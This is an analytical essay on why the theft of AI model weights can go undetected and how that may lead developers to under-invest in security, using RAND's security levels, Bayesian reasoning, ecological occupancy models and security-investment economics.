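# Undetected theft and how organisations judge the security that AI model weights need

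## Model weights, and why their theft can go unnoticed

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer chooses the model's structure, feeds it a very large amount of data, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the numbers until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the finished numbers can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models secret and sell access over the internet, so customers can send text and get text back without having access to the weights.

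A thief can copy a developer's model weights and leave the original in place, so the developer may not know about the theft. Yet the developer bears the cost of guarding the weights every working day. That imbalance may lead developers to protect weights too little. Other pressures encourage more security than the danger warrants, and the evidence on which effect is stronger comes from several fields whose researchers rarely cite each other.

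### What a thief gains

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that weights are a good target because they condense all the expensive inputs of training into one file. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and needs only the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of its parts before training begins, and computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the weights anyway.

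A stolen weight file gives the thief "immediate, deployable capability", according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Stolen research methods, such as a training recipe, are worth little to someone who lacks the chips, data and engineers to carry them out.

The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A company that serves its model over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, notes that developers are less able to monitor use once people run a model on their own machines. Training a model to refuse does not help much either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen training examples can remove such safeguards in minutes. The concern there is with published weights, but someone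 with stolen weights is in the same position as someone who downloaded published ones.

*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), a survey of models that run on devices such as drones and heart monitors, points out that an owner can cut off future updates and keys but cannot recall stolen weights. Watermarks, which hide a mark of ownership in the weights, can help prove where a model came from, but they don't stop a thief from using it in private.

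There is a decent argument that stolen weights are worth less than all this suggests. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which training costs level off while models need far more computation each time they answer. Running a stolen model at the scale of today's leading services would then cost more than the theft had saved in training. This seems right for a commercial rival. It is less reassuring about an intelligence service that wants the model for a limited number of operations, because its running costs would be small compared with what it already spends on hacking.

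### Why the loss can stay invisible

Many crimes become obvious to their victims. Ransomware criminals encrypt a victim's files and sell back the key, so they have to make contact to collect the money. In the investigations behind the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the yearly survey by Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, the attackers themselves informed the victim in 44% of ransomware cases, against 14% of cases overall. Payment fraud takes money from an account, and someone notices when the books fail to balance. A weight thief copies the weights, leaves the originals in place and makes no demand. The thief also usually has good reason to stay quiet, because a developer who learns of the theft will close the way in. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, describes the same split among intruders generally, with criminal groups optimising for immediate impact and spies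 and malicious insiders optimising for keeping their access.

Copying the weights can leave traces. Frontier models (the most advanced of their time) take up terabytes, which RAND argues makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. A terabyte takes about 17 minutes to transfer at a gigabyte per second but eleven or twelve days at a megabyte per second, and a security team might well notice unusual traffic lasting that long. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply over whether limiting transfer speeds works in practice and how much it burdens legitimate users. A thief with physical access can instead copy the file to a drive and carry it out.

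Evidence of a theft can also disappear. Mandiant reports that some intruders wipe system logs and disguise changes to files, and that some companies delete their logs after 90 days, even though the intruder arrived long before the oldest remaining log. Such a company may discover the break-in but never learn whether its weights were stolen. This case falls between a theft the owner knows about and one it doesn't suspect at all.

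If an organisation doesn't notice its weights being copied, it can learn of the theft only from a later outside event. The thief might publish the weights, sell a service that behaves suspiciously like the original, or boast about the theft, but a careful thief can avoid all three. A government agency might also discover that someone else has the weights and warn the organisation.

### Attackers and security levels

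How likely a theft is, and how likely the owner is to notice it, depends heavily on the attacker. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matches each with the security level a system needs to withstand it. These levels, SL1 to SL5, are cumulative.

| Level | Attacks it should withstand | Rough upper size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
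| SL2 | OC2: professionals looking for easy openings | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with less money and much better access |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | OC5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, with state infrastructure built over decades |

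RAND estimates that the most capable states can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, so attacks of that class are not rare. RAND says that systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so, and in 2024 it judged SL5 out of reach. The scale is still in use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted it unchanged in 2026, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to turn its highest level into a working standard for AI data centres.

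These levels rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, compiled 38 routes to the weights, and asked which attackers could use which route. Nobody had a tally of attempted weight thefts to check the answers against. The experts largely agreed about amateurs and ordinary criminals, and about what SL1 and SL2 require. They disagreed widely about states: some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A lack of feedback could explain this pattern, since experts can learn from many discovered thefts by less capable attackers but very few by the most capable ones. Government secrecy would produce the same pattern, though, so it is weak evidence for that explanation.

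### Detection probability, dwell time and near misses

An undetected theft is a successful copying of weights that the owner has not discovered, whether or not it ever will. The detection probability, written *d*, is the chance that a theft, if it happens, is discovered by its victim within the period considered:

$$d = P(\text{victim discovers the theft within the period} \mid \text{a theft happens})$$

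The value of *d* depends on the period, because a theft that stays hidden for one year may be discovered within five. If a developer suffered four thefts over some years and *d* for that span was 0.25, it would learn of one on average. A theft counts as discovered only if the owner learns that the weights were copied, not just that there was an intruder.

Some of the tools that prevent theft also reveal it. For monitoring, RAND's SL1 includes little more than an access log, while SL3 adds honeypots (decoys that no honest user has reason to touch) and automated searches for anomalies. A poorly protected developer is therefore likely to have a low *d* as well, and its clean record may reflect weak monitoring more than an absence of theft. If it installs better monitoring, it may record more thefts even though its security has improved.

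Dwell time cannot stand in for *d*, although people often use it that way. It is the time between an intruder's first entry and the discovery of the intrusion ("from compromise to detection", in Google Cloud's words), so it exists only for intrusions that somebody discovered. The median of 14 days in Mandiant's cases from 2025 therefore excludes every intruder who was never found.

Feedback asymmetry means that the drawbacks of too much security appear at once, while the harm from too little may appear late or never. A near miss is an event that could have ended in serious loss but by chance did not. Suppose a developer discovers that a copy of its weights sat for a week on a server open to the internet, and finds no downloads in the logs. This was a near miss if the logs are complete, but if they are not, the developer may be mistaking an undetected theft for a near miss.

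Successful prevention looks unnecessary because it leaves nothing to see. This is the sense of "prevention paradox" that matters for security budgets. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used the phrase differently, to mean that a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each participant.

### Harm without discovery, and who bears it

A thief can use a stolen model whether or not its owner knows about the theft. An undetected theft can therefore do as much harm as a detected one, and possibly more, because nobody tightens security or warns potential victims.

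Part of what a breach costs a company comes from its discovery, which can lead to an investigation, scrutiny from regulators and the loss of customers. Mandiant warns of "severe regulatory and reputational damage" when a company has to disclose the worst case because it cannot prove a milder one. A theft that is never discovered spares the company these costs. The company may still lose business if a rival exploits the model, but it may put the loss down to ordinary competition.

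Much of the remaining harm may fall on outsiders, such as the targets of a cyberattack carried out with the stolen model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, developers bear only some of the potential harm from the risks their models create. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), compares these harms to pollution and adds that, in economic theory, a long delay between an action and its consequences can lead companies to invest too little in reducing risk. It also notes that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are lacking. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose public funding for security measures that no single company can justify commercially.

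This problem is separate from that of undetected theft. A developer that knew the exact probability of theft might still spend too little from society's point of view, because others would bear the damage. From here on, "under-securing" refers only to protecting weights less than the developer itself would if it knew the true probability of theft. Better information could correct under-securing, but the harm to outsiders would still fall on them.

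### The claim in four links

The claim that undetected theft leads developers to protect weights too little is a chain of four links, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Thefts of weights can stay hidden from the owner. Breach statistics, case histories and the known incidents at AI developers bear on this, with the common weakness that they include only what somebody found. Red-team exercises, authorised simulated attacks that test whether defenders can stop or notice a real one, avoid the weakness, because the testers know exactly what they took. Experts' testimony is harder to use. Gekker and colleagues write that disclosed attacks are only a fraction of actual ones, but three of them work for a firm that sells security assessments to AI developers. National security experts told RAND that most of the sophisticated state attacks they knew of never became public. An attack can stay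 out of the newspapers and still be well known to its victim, so that testimony reveals less about *d* than it first appears to.

2. The costs of security are visible. The evidence lies in what developers have decided and how they have explained it, and RAND expects SL4 to demand serious sacrifices of productivity. Not every cost shows, however. No ledger records the experiment a researcher gave up on because access took too long, or the engineer who took a job somewhere less strict. If enough of the cost is of this kind, the asymmetry shrinks and might even reverse.

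3. People take "none detected" for "none happened". Statistical theory can work out how much comfort a clean record justifies for a given *d*; experiments can show how much comfort people actually take. The answer may differ within one company. Security specialists learn to distrust silence, and RAND's advice for SL3 is to assume that attackers already have unexpected access. Whether the executives who set the budget think the same way is another matter.

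4. Security is then set too low. Theories of security investment, studies of how organisations judge prevention and the developers' own record all bear on this link, which is the hardest to establish. A mistaken belief need not produce a mistaken budget: a manager who thinks theft unlikely may still overspend out of fear of blame, or because a customer or regulator insists. And if thefts really are rare, people who read silence as safety will have reasoned badly and arrived at roughly the right answer. To show under-securing one has to compare a developer's choices with those it would make if it knew the true probability of theft, which the developer itself probably does not know.

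## Statistical theory: what a record of no detected thefts shows

A developer that has gone several years without discovering a theft has learned something about its risk, but how much depends on how good it is at discovering thefts. Let *p* be the probability that someone steals its weights in a given year. With a detection probability of *d*, the developer discovers a theft in any one year with probability *pd*. If the years are independent and bring at most one theft each, the chance of *n* years without a detected theft is

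$$P(\text{no detected theft in } n \text{ years}) = (1 - pd)^n$$

Suppose the probability of a theft in any year, *p*, is 0.30 and the probability of detecting a theft, *d*, is 0.1. The chance of five years without a detected theft is 0.97 to the fifth power, or about 86%. The chance of at least one theft in those five years is 83%, and learning that none was detected lowers it only to 80%.

Dividing the number of detected thefts by the number of years gives an estimate of *pd*, which is smaller than *p* unless detection is perfect. The developer in this example would suffer about thirty thefts a century and discover about three of them.

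The formula simplifies in three ways. Older thefts have had longer to come to light, so *d* is higher for the early years of a record than for the recent ones. The yearly risk also changes as models become more valuable, so early years without a detected theft are weak evidence about the present risk. Attacks may also come in bursts. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, use a process in which each attack raises the chance of another soon afterwards, and they cite studies in which such a process fits breach data better than a constant rate does. If attacks cluster in this way, five years without a detected theft might all fall within a single lull.

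### A Bayesian example

Bayes' rule determines how far evidence should change a belief. It multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

Take a developer that starts with two equally likely hypotheses. Under the low-risk hypothesis *p* is 0.02, or one theft in fifty years. Under the high-risk hypothesis *p* is 0.30, or nearly one theft every three years. After five years with no detected theft, the probability of the high-risk hypothesis is

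$$P(p = 0.30 \mid \text{five clean years}) = \frac{(1 - 0.30d)^5}{(1 - 0.30d)^5 + (1 - 0.02d)^5}$$

| Detection probability *d* | Chance of five clean years if *p* = 0.02 | Chance of five clean years if *p* = 0.30 | Probability that *p* = 0.30 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 17% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 44% | 32% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 68% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 86% | 46% |

If the developer detects every theft, five years with no detected thefts lower the probability of the high-risk hypothesis from 50% to 16%. If it has only a 10% chance of detecting a theft (*d* = 0.1), the same record lowers the probability only to 46%, because a clean record is then nearly as likely under high risk as under low risk. The developer would need about 59 clean years to get down to 16%.

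A real developer is unlikely to know *d* this exactly. Suppose it thinks *d* is equally likely to be 1 or 0.1, whatever the value of *p*. The clean record then lowers the probability of the high-risk hypothesis to 35%. It also raises the probability that *d* is 0.1 from 50% to 63%, because weak monitoring makes a clean record more likely.

### What five clean years can rule out

The Bayesian answer depends on the fifty-fifty starting point. A confidence bound does without one: it is the largest value of *pd* at which so clean a record would still have a 5% chance of occurring. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect of interest. Setting the chance of *n* clean years equal to 0.05 and solving gives

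$$pd \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After five years without a detected theft, the upper bound on *pd* is about 0.45, so *p* can be as high as 0.45 divided by *d*. The record therefore excludes yearly theft probabilities above 0.45 if detection is perfect, but only those above 0.90 if *d* is 0.5. If *d* is below 0.45, the record excludes no value of *p*, because a developer whose weights were stolen every year would still have more than a 5% chance of detecting none of the thefts. Ruling out a *p* of 0.30 takes nine years without a detected theft if detection is perfect, and 99 if *d* is 0.1.

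Carter and Woolson's example concerns a cancer drug that can cause hearing loss. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and all seven keep their hearing, one can be 90% confident that the rate of hearing loss under that treatment is below 31%. The calculation assumes that the doctors would notice hearing loss in any of the seven. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise medical trials, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long when a trial has found no harm. A security manager whose records show no thefts could ask much the same questions. *Missing data as data* uses burglary as an example. If 99% of a city's people answer and none has had a burglary, burglary is probably rare there, but the same result from only 10% of the people is much weaker evidence.

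Pooling records helps a little. If ten developers each had five clean years and shared the same *p* and *d*, the fifty company-years would cap *pd* at about 0.058. If *d* were 0.1, the yearly probability of theft could still be as high as 0.58.

### Why detection counts cannot separate *p* from *d*

A longer record makes the estimate of *pd* more precise but does not separate *p* from *d*. Suppose a developer has detected one theft in ten years. That record is equally likely whether *p* = 0.1 and *d* = 1, *p* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.5, or *p* = 1 (a theft every year) and *d* = 0.1.

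Statisticians face this problem wherever people report only some events. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard model, in which events happen at some average rate and each has some probability of being recorded. The distribution of the count depends only on the product of the rate and the probability, so the count is always consistent with every event having been recorded. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) proves that the number of observed incidents does not determine the reporting rate. Tracking counts over time does not help much either. *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models* (2020), a study of disease surveillance, finds that models with different reporting probabilities fit the same series of cases almost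 equally well.

Extra information can help separate *p* from *d*, such as a variable that affects reporting but not the number of events. A developer would struggle to find one. A larger monitoring budget raises *d*, but it may also lower *p* by deterring thieves or stopping them midway. Even a suitable variable may not be enough. Brennan and colleagues simulated 50 observations in which one variable affected the events and an independent one affected reporting. However strong they made the effect on reporting, they could not tell from the data whether that variable made reports more or less likely.

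### How ecologists separate presence from detection

Ecologists have the same problem with animals that hide, so they survey each site more than once. *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one* (MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues, 2002) considers sites that observers visit repeatedly during one season. If observers hear a frog at a pond on any visit, they assume frogs were there all season and count every silent visit to that pond as a miss. They use how often these misses occur to estimate the detection probability.

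In a hypothetical survey, observers visit 100 ponds twice to listen for frogs. They hear frogs at 20 ponds on the first round and at 10 of those same 20 on the second, so a single visit detects frogs about half the time when they are present. The 20 ponds from the first round must then be about half of the occupied ponds, so about 40 ponds have frogs. If the observers also hear frogs at 10 new ponds on the second round, they have heard them at 30 ponds in total and can infer that about 10 more have frogs that nobody heard.

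The full method handles any number of visits. Write ψ for the probability that a site is occupied and *r* for the probability that one visit detects the species if it is there. A site where observers heard the species on the second and fourth of five visits contributes the probability

$$\psi \, r^2 (1-r)^3$$

A site with five silent visits has two possible explanations, and its probability adds them together:

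$$\psi (1-r)^5 + (1-\psi)$$

MacKenzie and colleagues multiply these terms over all sites and find the values of ψ and *r* that make the whole record most likely. They tried the method on wetlands in Maryland, where volunteers went out after sundown and listened for three minutes. The volunteers heard American toads at 10 of 29 wetlands, or 34%. The method estimated that toads were present at about 49%, with a standard error of around 13 percentage points. For spring peepers, a small frog, it raised the figure only from 83% to 85%.

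For theft, the sites would be developers and the visits would be separate searches for signs that someone had copied the weights. The model fits this case poorly because it treats visits as independent, but if an intruder has wiped the logs, every team that reads them will miss the theft. There are also few leading developers, and their *d* may be too low for the method. In simulations with 20 to 60 sites, MacKenzie and colleagues got reasonable estimates with five or more visits, each with at least a 0.3 chance of detection. They advise caution when detection is below 0.15, visits are few and estimated occupancy is close to 100%, because absence is then hard to distinguish from failure to detect.

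The approach also assumes that a site's status stays fixed, but this assumption is easier to relax. *Estimating site occupancy, colonization, and local extinction* extends the approach to sites that species settle or abandon between periods. This is closer to the situation with theft, which can happen in some years and not in others.

The basic method also assumes that observers never record a species that is absent. Miller et al. (2011), in *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur*, point out that observers do make this mistake and that ecologists have paid it less attention. In security it corresponds to a false alarm, and it biases the count upwards. Suppose that in a fraction *f* of the years in which a developer finds no real theft, it wrongly concludes that one took place. It then records a theft in a given year with probability

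$$pd + (1 - pd)f$$

If the yearly probability of theft (*p*) is 0.02 and the probability of detecting a theft (*d*) is 0.1, one false alarm every 55 years is enough to raise the recorded theft rate to the true rate. More frequent false alarms make the developer overestimate its risk. If *p* is 0.30 and *d* is unchanged, it would take more than one false alarm every four years to reach the true rate. Missed thefts therefore outweigh false alarms where theft is common, but a few false alarms can make the developer overestimate its risk where theft is rare.

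### Which thefts go missing

The probability of detecting a theft depends on who commits it. Suppose ordinary criminals commit 100 weight thefts, each with a 0.5 chance of discovery, and state intelligence services commit another 100, each with a 0.05 chance. On average, the victims would discover 50 of the criminals' thefts and 5 of the states'. Someone who studied only the known cases would attribute one theft in eleven to states, when the true share is half, and might conclude that defences against criminals deal with most of the problem.

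Searching again would not reveal the error. A second, independent search of all the victims would find about 25 of the 50 known criminal thefts again and probably none of the 5 known state thefts. The frog-pond calculation would then give a detection probability of 46% and a total of about 120 thefts, when the true total is 200. The hardest thefts to find are missing from both searches, so they barely affect the estimate. MacKenzie and colleagues say their model does not address differences between sites unless something measurable, such as habitat or weather, accounts for them.

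Better monitoring also distorts the record, by making it look worse. If a developer improves its security so that *p* falls from 0.30 to 0.15 and *d* rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the rate of theft halves but the rate of detected theft triples, from 0.03 to 0.09 a year. An executive who judged the security team by detected thefts would think it had failed.

In hospitals, too, the number of recorded cases depends partly on how hard people look. *Evaluation of surveillance bias* (2013) examines blood clots after surgery among 954,926 American patients and divides their hospitals into four groups by how often doctors scanned for clots. After adjustment for patients' risk, the group that scanned least recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000 patients and the group that scanned most recorded 13.5. Hospitals with better quality scores gave preventive treatment slightly more often, yet recorded more clots than hospitals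 with poor scores (6.4 against 4.8 per 1,000). Sicker patients could account for part of the gap if the adjustment was imperfect. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* (Mohan, Guru and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar spread among patients who received preventive drugs after severe head injuries. The recorded share with clots ranged from 5.5% to 20.7%, depending on how intensively doctors looked.

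The British government's figures on computer security present the same difficulty. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) found that 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack in the past year, against 42% of the smallest. It suggests that small firms may identify fewer incidents because their monitoring is less sophisticated. Large firms are presumably also more attractive targets, and the percentages alone are not enough to determine how much each explanation contributes.

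### The effect on spending

A simple economic model gives an idea of how much money is at stake. Let *s* be spending on security, *L* the developer's loss from a theft, and *p₀* the probability of theft with no spending. Each additional dollar reduces the remaining probability by the same proportion, at a rate *k*. The total expected cost is

$$C(s) = s + p_0 e^{-ks} L$$

The exponential curve is one of two that Gordon and Loeb used in 2002 in what became the standard model of security investment, which Callegaro and colleagues restate. Cost is lowest where one more dollar of security saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, that is, where

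$$k p_0 e^{-ks} L = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s^* = \frac{\ln(k p_0 L)}{k}$$

Now consider a decision-maker who takes detected thefts for all thefts. This person believes that the probability is *d* times its true value at every level of spending, and so spends

$$s_d = \frac{\ln(k d p_0 L)}{k}, \qquad \text{which leaves a shortfall of} \qquad s^* - s_d = \frac{\ln(1/d)}{k}$$

The result does not depend on the loss *L* or the starting risk *p₀*. If each $10 million spent halves the risk and *d* is 1/8, the decision-maker underestimates the risk by three halvings and so spends $30 million too little.

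If *p₀* is 0.30 and a theft would cause a loss of $1 billion, the right budget is about $44 million, but the decision-maker spends $14 million. If the loss would be $10 billion, the right budget is $77 million and the decision-maker spends $47 million. In both cases, spending $30 million too little makes theft eight times as likely as it would be with the right budget. This adds about $101 million in expected losses, for a net cost of $71 million.

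The shortfall is fixed only when the loss is large enough. Below about $385 million in this example, the decision-maker spends nothing and the gap is less than $30 million. The fixed shortfall also depends on the exponential curve. On Gordon and Loeb's other curve, returns diminish more slowly and the shortfall grows with the loss. In one version, a *d* of 1/8 shrinks a large budget to roughly 35% of its proper size. Neither curve allows for an attacker who responds to the defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs against gains, and finds that the Gordon–Loeb budget is then too low for a broad range of systems. The budget would be too low even if the developer knew *p* perfectly.

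The assumption that an undetected theft costs the developer as much as a detected one is probably more doubtful, since discovery brings costs of its own. If an undetected theft costs the developer half as much, the shortfall drops from $30 million to about $22 million, and if it costs a tenth as much, to about $8 million. If it costs the developer nothing, there is no shortfall, because only detected thefts then hurt the developer. Undetected thefts could still harm outsiders badly, but that harm is not part of under-securing.

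### Whether a careful reasoner would be misled

A developer can avoid confusing *pd* with *p* by using the right value of *d* in Bayes' rule. In the earlier example, this gives the correct answer of 46%. The developer learns little from its five-year record, but it isn't falsely reassured.

Uncertainty about *p₀* may even raise spending. In an example with the same spending curve and a loss of $1 billion, *p₀* is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.30. A developer that knew the true value would spend about $5 million in the low-risk case and $44 million in the high-risk case, an average of $24 million. A developer that does not know acts on the average probability, 0.16, and spends $35 million. It spends more than $24 million because, on this curve, spending too little costs more than spending too much by the same amount. It would overspend by $30 million if the risk turned out to be low and underspend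 by $9 million if it turned out to be high.

A developer will therefore be biased towards too little security only if it ignores or overestimates *d*. If it underestimates *d*, it will be biased towards too much. A developer that discovers half of all thefts but believes it discovers an eighth will multiply its count by eight when it should multiply by two, and on the same curve it will spend $20 million too much.

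Prior beliefs also reduce how much a developer underspends when it overestimates its ability to detect theft. Suppose the developer in the Bayesian example has a *d* of 0.1 but assumes that detection is perfect. After five years with no detected thefts, it will put the yearly risk at 6.4%, when the evidence supports 15%. On the spending curve, that error leads it to underspend by about $12 million. A developer that had no prior beliefs and took the long-run rate of detected thefts for the true rate would underspend by $33 million.

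The objection is weaker on where the careful reasoner gets *d*. A count of detected thefts cannot supply it, and Bayes' rule works badly without it. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) gives an extreme case. If the analyst starts by treating every reporting probability as equally likely, and uses a standard prior meant to assume little about the rate of events, the expected true number of events is infinite, because the data cannot rule out an enormous number of events that each have a minute chance of being reported. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) likewise holds that analysts need outside information to draw meaningful conclusions about true counts. Brennan and colleagues cite an analysis of tuberculosis in Brazil that took its starting assumption about reporting from World Health Organization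 estimates, and whose results depended strongly on that assumption.

A developer's estimate of *p* will therefore largely reflect what it already believed about its own monitoring. Managers who overrate their monitoring will get false comfort from a clean record even if they apply Bayes' rule perfectly. A developer can check that belief by staging thefts and counting how many its staff notice. Experiments are needed to show whether people allow for missing feedback when nobody prompts them.

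## Theories of security investment and learning from results

A developer sets its security budget repeatedly, so it can spend little this year and more next year if something goes wrong. Economists and computer scientists have worked out when this is a sensible plan. The case for low initial spending is better than one might expect, but it assumes that victims find out about attacks.

### The iterated weakest link

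*The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models a company that guards one valuable asset against *n* threats, each with a matching defence. The company knows what the defences cost, because firewalls and monitoring systems have known prices, but it is unsure how much each attack would cost the attacker. It ranks the threats from cheapest to most expensive for the attacker as best it can. A parameter σ sets how wrong the ranking is likely to be, and σ = 0 means that it is exact.

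The game then repeats three steps:

1. The company chooses which threats to defend against.
2. The attacker, who knows the true cost of every attack, picks the cheapest threat still open and attacks if it pays.
3. The company sees which threat the attacker used and can block it before the next round.

Payment cards in Britain are a similar case. When banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. But they had not foreseen how quickly fraudsters would move to foreign cash machines and to purchases without the card present. Many banks then began issuing devices that check PINs for online payments too.

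In the numerical example, the asset is worth $1 million and earns 5% a round. There are 25 threats, and a successful attack costs the company $25,000. The company expects the cheapest attack to cost the attacker $15,000 and each one after that to cost $1,000 more. If it knows these costs exactly, it blocks 11 threats and suffers no attacks. This makes sense if the attacker gains what the company loses, because the twelfth attack would cost the attacker $26,000 and bring in $25,000.

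Böhme and Moore compare a company that must choose all its defences at the start with one that can add more after each round. The return on security spending is the loss avoided minus the spending, as a percentage of the spending.

| σ | All defences chosen at the start: number | Rounds attacked | Return | Defences can follow later: number at the start | Rounds attacked | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
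| 0 | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | – | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | – | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

At moderate uncertainty (σ = 1), the company that can react later starts with 9 defences, while the one that can't starts with 12. It suffers more than twice as many attacks but still does better financially. The returns in the table imply that it spends about $15,400 a round on defence instead of $18,600, while its average loss from attacks is about $1,500 instead of $600. Under greater uncertainty, a company that has to commit in advance defends nothing, because it has too little idea where to start. One that can react still defends against the likeliest threats and learns about the others from the attacks that follow.

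Böhme and Moore conclude that some of the breaches in the news may be "unavoidable side-effects of smart defense strategies". However, they find that a company facing moderate uncertainty should invest more at the start if its defences have large upfront costs. They also note that their model covers only the company's own losses, so the harm to others may still justify public intervention.

### The value of waiting

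Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn reached a similar conclusion in 2003 using the theory of real options, which puts a value on the freedom to postpone a decision. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) repeats their example. A company can hire security consultants for the year for a non-refundable $1 million. The consultants would prevent either $200,000 or $40,000 a month in losses from breaches, with equal probability. The expected saving is therefore $120,000 a month, so hiring them at once is worth an average of $440,000 over the year after the fee.

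After one month, however, the company will know which figure is right. If it is $200,000, the company can still hire the consultants for the other 11 months at the full fee and gain $1.2 million. If it is $40,000, the company can decide not to hire them and keep its money. Waiting is therefore worth half of $1.2 million, or $600,000, which is $160,000 more than hiring at once. The advantage of waiting grows with the uncertainty and with how hard it is to get the money back.

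Companies do seem to wait. Gordon and colleagues studied four that had suffered major breaches (Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase) and found that such firms raise their security spending immediately and significantly afterwards. After its 2013 breach, the retailer Target announced that it would speed up a planned investment of about $100 million in chip cards and card readers. A company following the wait-and-see strategy would act this way, but so would one whose executives had ignored the danger until a breach happened, so the pattern cannot show that waiting was wise.

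### Waiting when attacks stay hidden

Both arguments for waiting assume that the victim learns from the attack. In the consultancy example, suppose the company has probability *d* of discovering the breaches in a $200,000 month, and otherwise mistakes it for a $40,000 month. A quiet month could then mean either that losses were low or that the company missed the breaches. A company that reasons correctly about this should wait only if *d* is above about 0.73. If *d* is below about 0.53, it would hire the consultants even after a quiet month, so waiting would only delay the hiring by a month and cost it $120,000.

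A company that takes a quiet month as proof of low risk does much worse. If *d* is 0.1, it hires the consultants only one time in twenty, and its plan is worth $60,000 on average. It would have gained $440,000 by hiring them at once.

A similar calculation works for the weakest-link game. Suppose an attacker who finds a usable threat repeats the attack every round until the company blocks it. Over *T* rounds, the expected number of successful attacks is

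$$N = \frac{1 - (1-d)^T}{d}$$

Say a defence costs $2,000 a round, the game lasts 20 rounds, and there is a one-in-five chance that the attacker can use this particular threat. Each successful attack costs $25,000. Defending from the start costs $40,000. Waiting costs

$$0.2 \times [25{,}000\,N + 2{,}000\,(20 - N)]$$

| Detection probability *d* | Expected attacks if the threat is usable | Expected cost of waiting |
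|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $12,600 |
| 0.5 | 2 | $17,200 |
| 0.25 | 4 | $26,300 |
| 0.1 | 8.8 | $48,400 |
| 0 | 20 | $100,000 |

Waiting is the better plan here as long as *d* is above about 0.14, so modest monitoring can be enough when each loss is small and the attacker keeps coming back. But a company that overrates its monitoring may wait when it should defend. If it believes it detects every attack, it will wait and expect to pay $12,600. If *d* is really 0.1, it will pay $48,400 on average, more than the defence would have cost.

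If the company never discovers any attack, the third step of the game disappears and the company must again choose everything in advance. If it understands this, the effect on its spending depends on how uncertain it is. At σ = 1 it should raise its initial defences from 9 to 12, but at σ = 4 it should cut them from 7 to none. The second case may apply to the most capable attackers, since the experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about what would stop a state. A developer that shares that uncertainty and expects no feedback might reason correctly and still decide that defending against states is hopeless.

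A developer can also get more feedback about some attackers than others. With the detection probabilities used earlier, 0.5 for thefts by criminals and 0.05 for thefts by states, it will have suffered an average of two thefts by criminals by the time it learns which route they use, and twenty by states. It will therefore mostly repair the routes that criminals take.

Weight theft also differs from card fraud in how much damage one attack can do, which weakens the case for waiting. In Böhme and Moore's example, one attack costs 2.5% of the asset's value, or half of what the asset earns in a round, so the company can afford to learn from attacks. A single theft of model weights may be most of the loss a developer has to fear, and fixing the vulnerability afterwards does not recover the weights. The fix still helps protect the next model, and developers replace their models often. But a developer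 that relies on learning from thefts must have at least one model stolen first, even if *d* is 1.

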